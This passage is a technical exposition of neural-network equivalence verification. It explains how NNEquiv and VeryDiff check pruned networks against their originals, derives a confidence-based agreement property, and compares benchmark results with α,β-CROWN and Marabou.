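Differential verification compares two networks layer by layer, so they must have the same number of layers. For networks with different structures, Teuber and colleagues developed NNEquiv. It sends the input region through the first network and splits the region wherever a ReLU can switch, so that the network is affine on each part. It then sends each part through the second network and splits again. Both networks are affine on each resulting part, so a linear program can find their largest difference there.

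Similar networks can cause numerical problems for this method. Two almost identical ReLUs switch at almost the same inputs, which leaves a very thin part of the region between them. In one case, a linear programming solver returned very different maxima for the same problem depending on earlier requests, or reported that the problem was infeasible. If the tool then discards that part of the region, it may discard a counterexample too. Teuber and colleagues therefore use double precision and discard a part only after a solver that uses exact fractions has confirmed at least once that it is empty.

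Splitting at every ReLU took 54,390 seconds for nine benchmark instances. Approximating the ReLUs first, and splitting only when the bounds were too loose, reduced this to 2,489 seconds.

### VeryDiff and confident predictions

VeryDiff, which Teuber and colleagues presented in 2025, combines differential verification with linear expressions that track the shared input. It computes bounds for $f$, $g$ and $f - g$ together and halves the input region if the bounds are too loose. It splits only the inputs, so it isn't complete.

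Bounds on the difference helped VeryDiff prove $\varepsilon$-equivalence, but slowed it down when it checked whether both networks always predict the same class. If two classes are nearly tied in $f$, a tiny difference can change the prediction in $g$. A pruned network will almost always classify some input in a large region differently from the original, so the two networks are usually not equivalent in this sense there.

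Teuber and colleagues therefore propose a weaker property. The networks must agree wherever $f$ is confident, meaning that the softmax of its outputs gives some class a value of at least $\delta$, where $\delta$ is at least 1/2 and below 1. The other classes then share at most $1 - \delta$. Since the ratio of two softmax values is $e$ raised to the difference of their scores, the confident class leads every other class by at least

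$$\ln\frac{\delta}{1 - \delta}.$$

For $\delta = 0.9$, the lead is at least $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. If every output of $g$ is within 1 of the corresponding output of $f$, the lead can shrink by at most 2, so $g$ predicts the same class.

VeryDiff uses this condition on the lead instead of the softmax. With ten classes, a lead of exactly $\ln 9$ over each of the other nine gives a confidence of only 0.5. VeryDiff therefore also has to prove agreement for some inputs on which $f$ is less confident than required, which makes the proof harder but keeps it sound.

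The table compares VeryDiff with other tools on pruned networks. The particle classifiers are for CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where pruning is attractive because networks must respond very quickly. The speed-up is the median over the proofs and counterexamples that both tools found.

| Networks and property | Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Speed-up of VeryDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, $\varepsilon$-equivalence | VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | – |
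| | α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 15.4 |
| | Marabou | 110 | 109 | 141.3 |
| | NNEquiv | 37 | 142 | 37.3 |
| MNIST, $\varepsilon$-equivalence | VeryDiff | 352 | 62 | – |
| | α,β-CROWN | 175 | 110 | 516.9 |
| | Marabou | 10 | 24 | 183.9 |
| | NNEquiv | 0 | 103 | 12.6 |
| Particle classifiers, same class when confident | VeryDiff | 77 | not compared | – |
| | α,β-CROWN | 18 | not compared | 324.5 |

Teuber and colleagues caution that VeryDiff's speed-up over α,β-CROWN on MNIST may be exaggerated, because α,β-CROWN spent 80% of its time refining bounds for individual neurons. The proof counts don't have this problem. On MNIST, α,β-CROWN and NNEquiv both found more counterexamples than VeryDiff. The advantage of differential verification may also shrink as the two networks' weights differ more.

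The number of proofs for the particle classifiers means little without the value of $\delta$. VeryDiff and α,β-CROWN gave the same guarantee on three networks, but only for $\delta = 1 - 10^{-7}$, so the guarantee covers only inputs on which the original network is almost certain. A robustness proof for the original network applies to the pruned one only where the original's confidence reaches $\delta$.

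VeryDiff's soundness theorem treats both networks as functions on real numbers and doesn't cover rounding in VeryDiff's own calculations. Users also have to trust that the program implements the bounds and reads both model files correctly. The method can handle a quantised network if only its weights are rounded, since rounded weights are still real numbers. If the network also rounds its intermediate results, the bounds must include the resulting errors, which requires a specialised tool such as QEBVerif.
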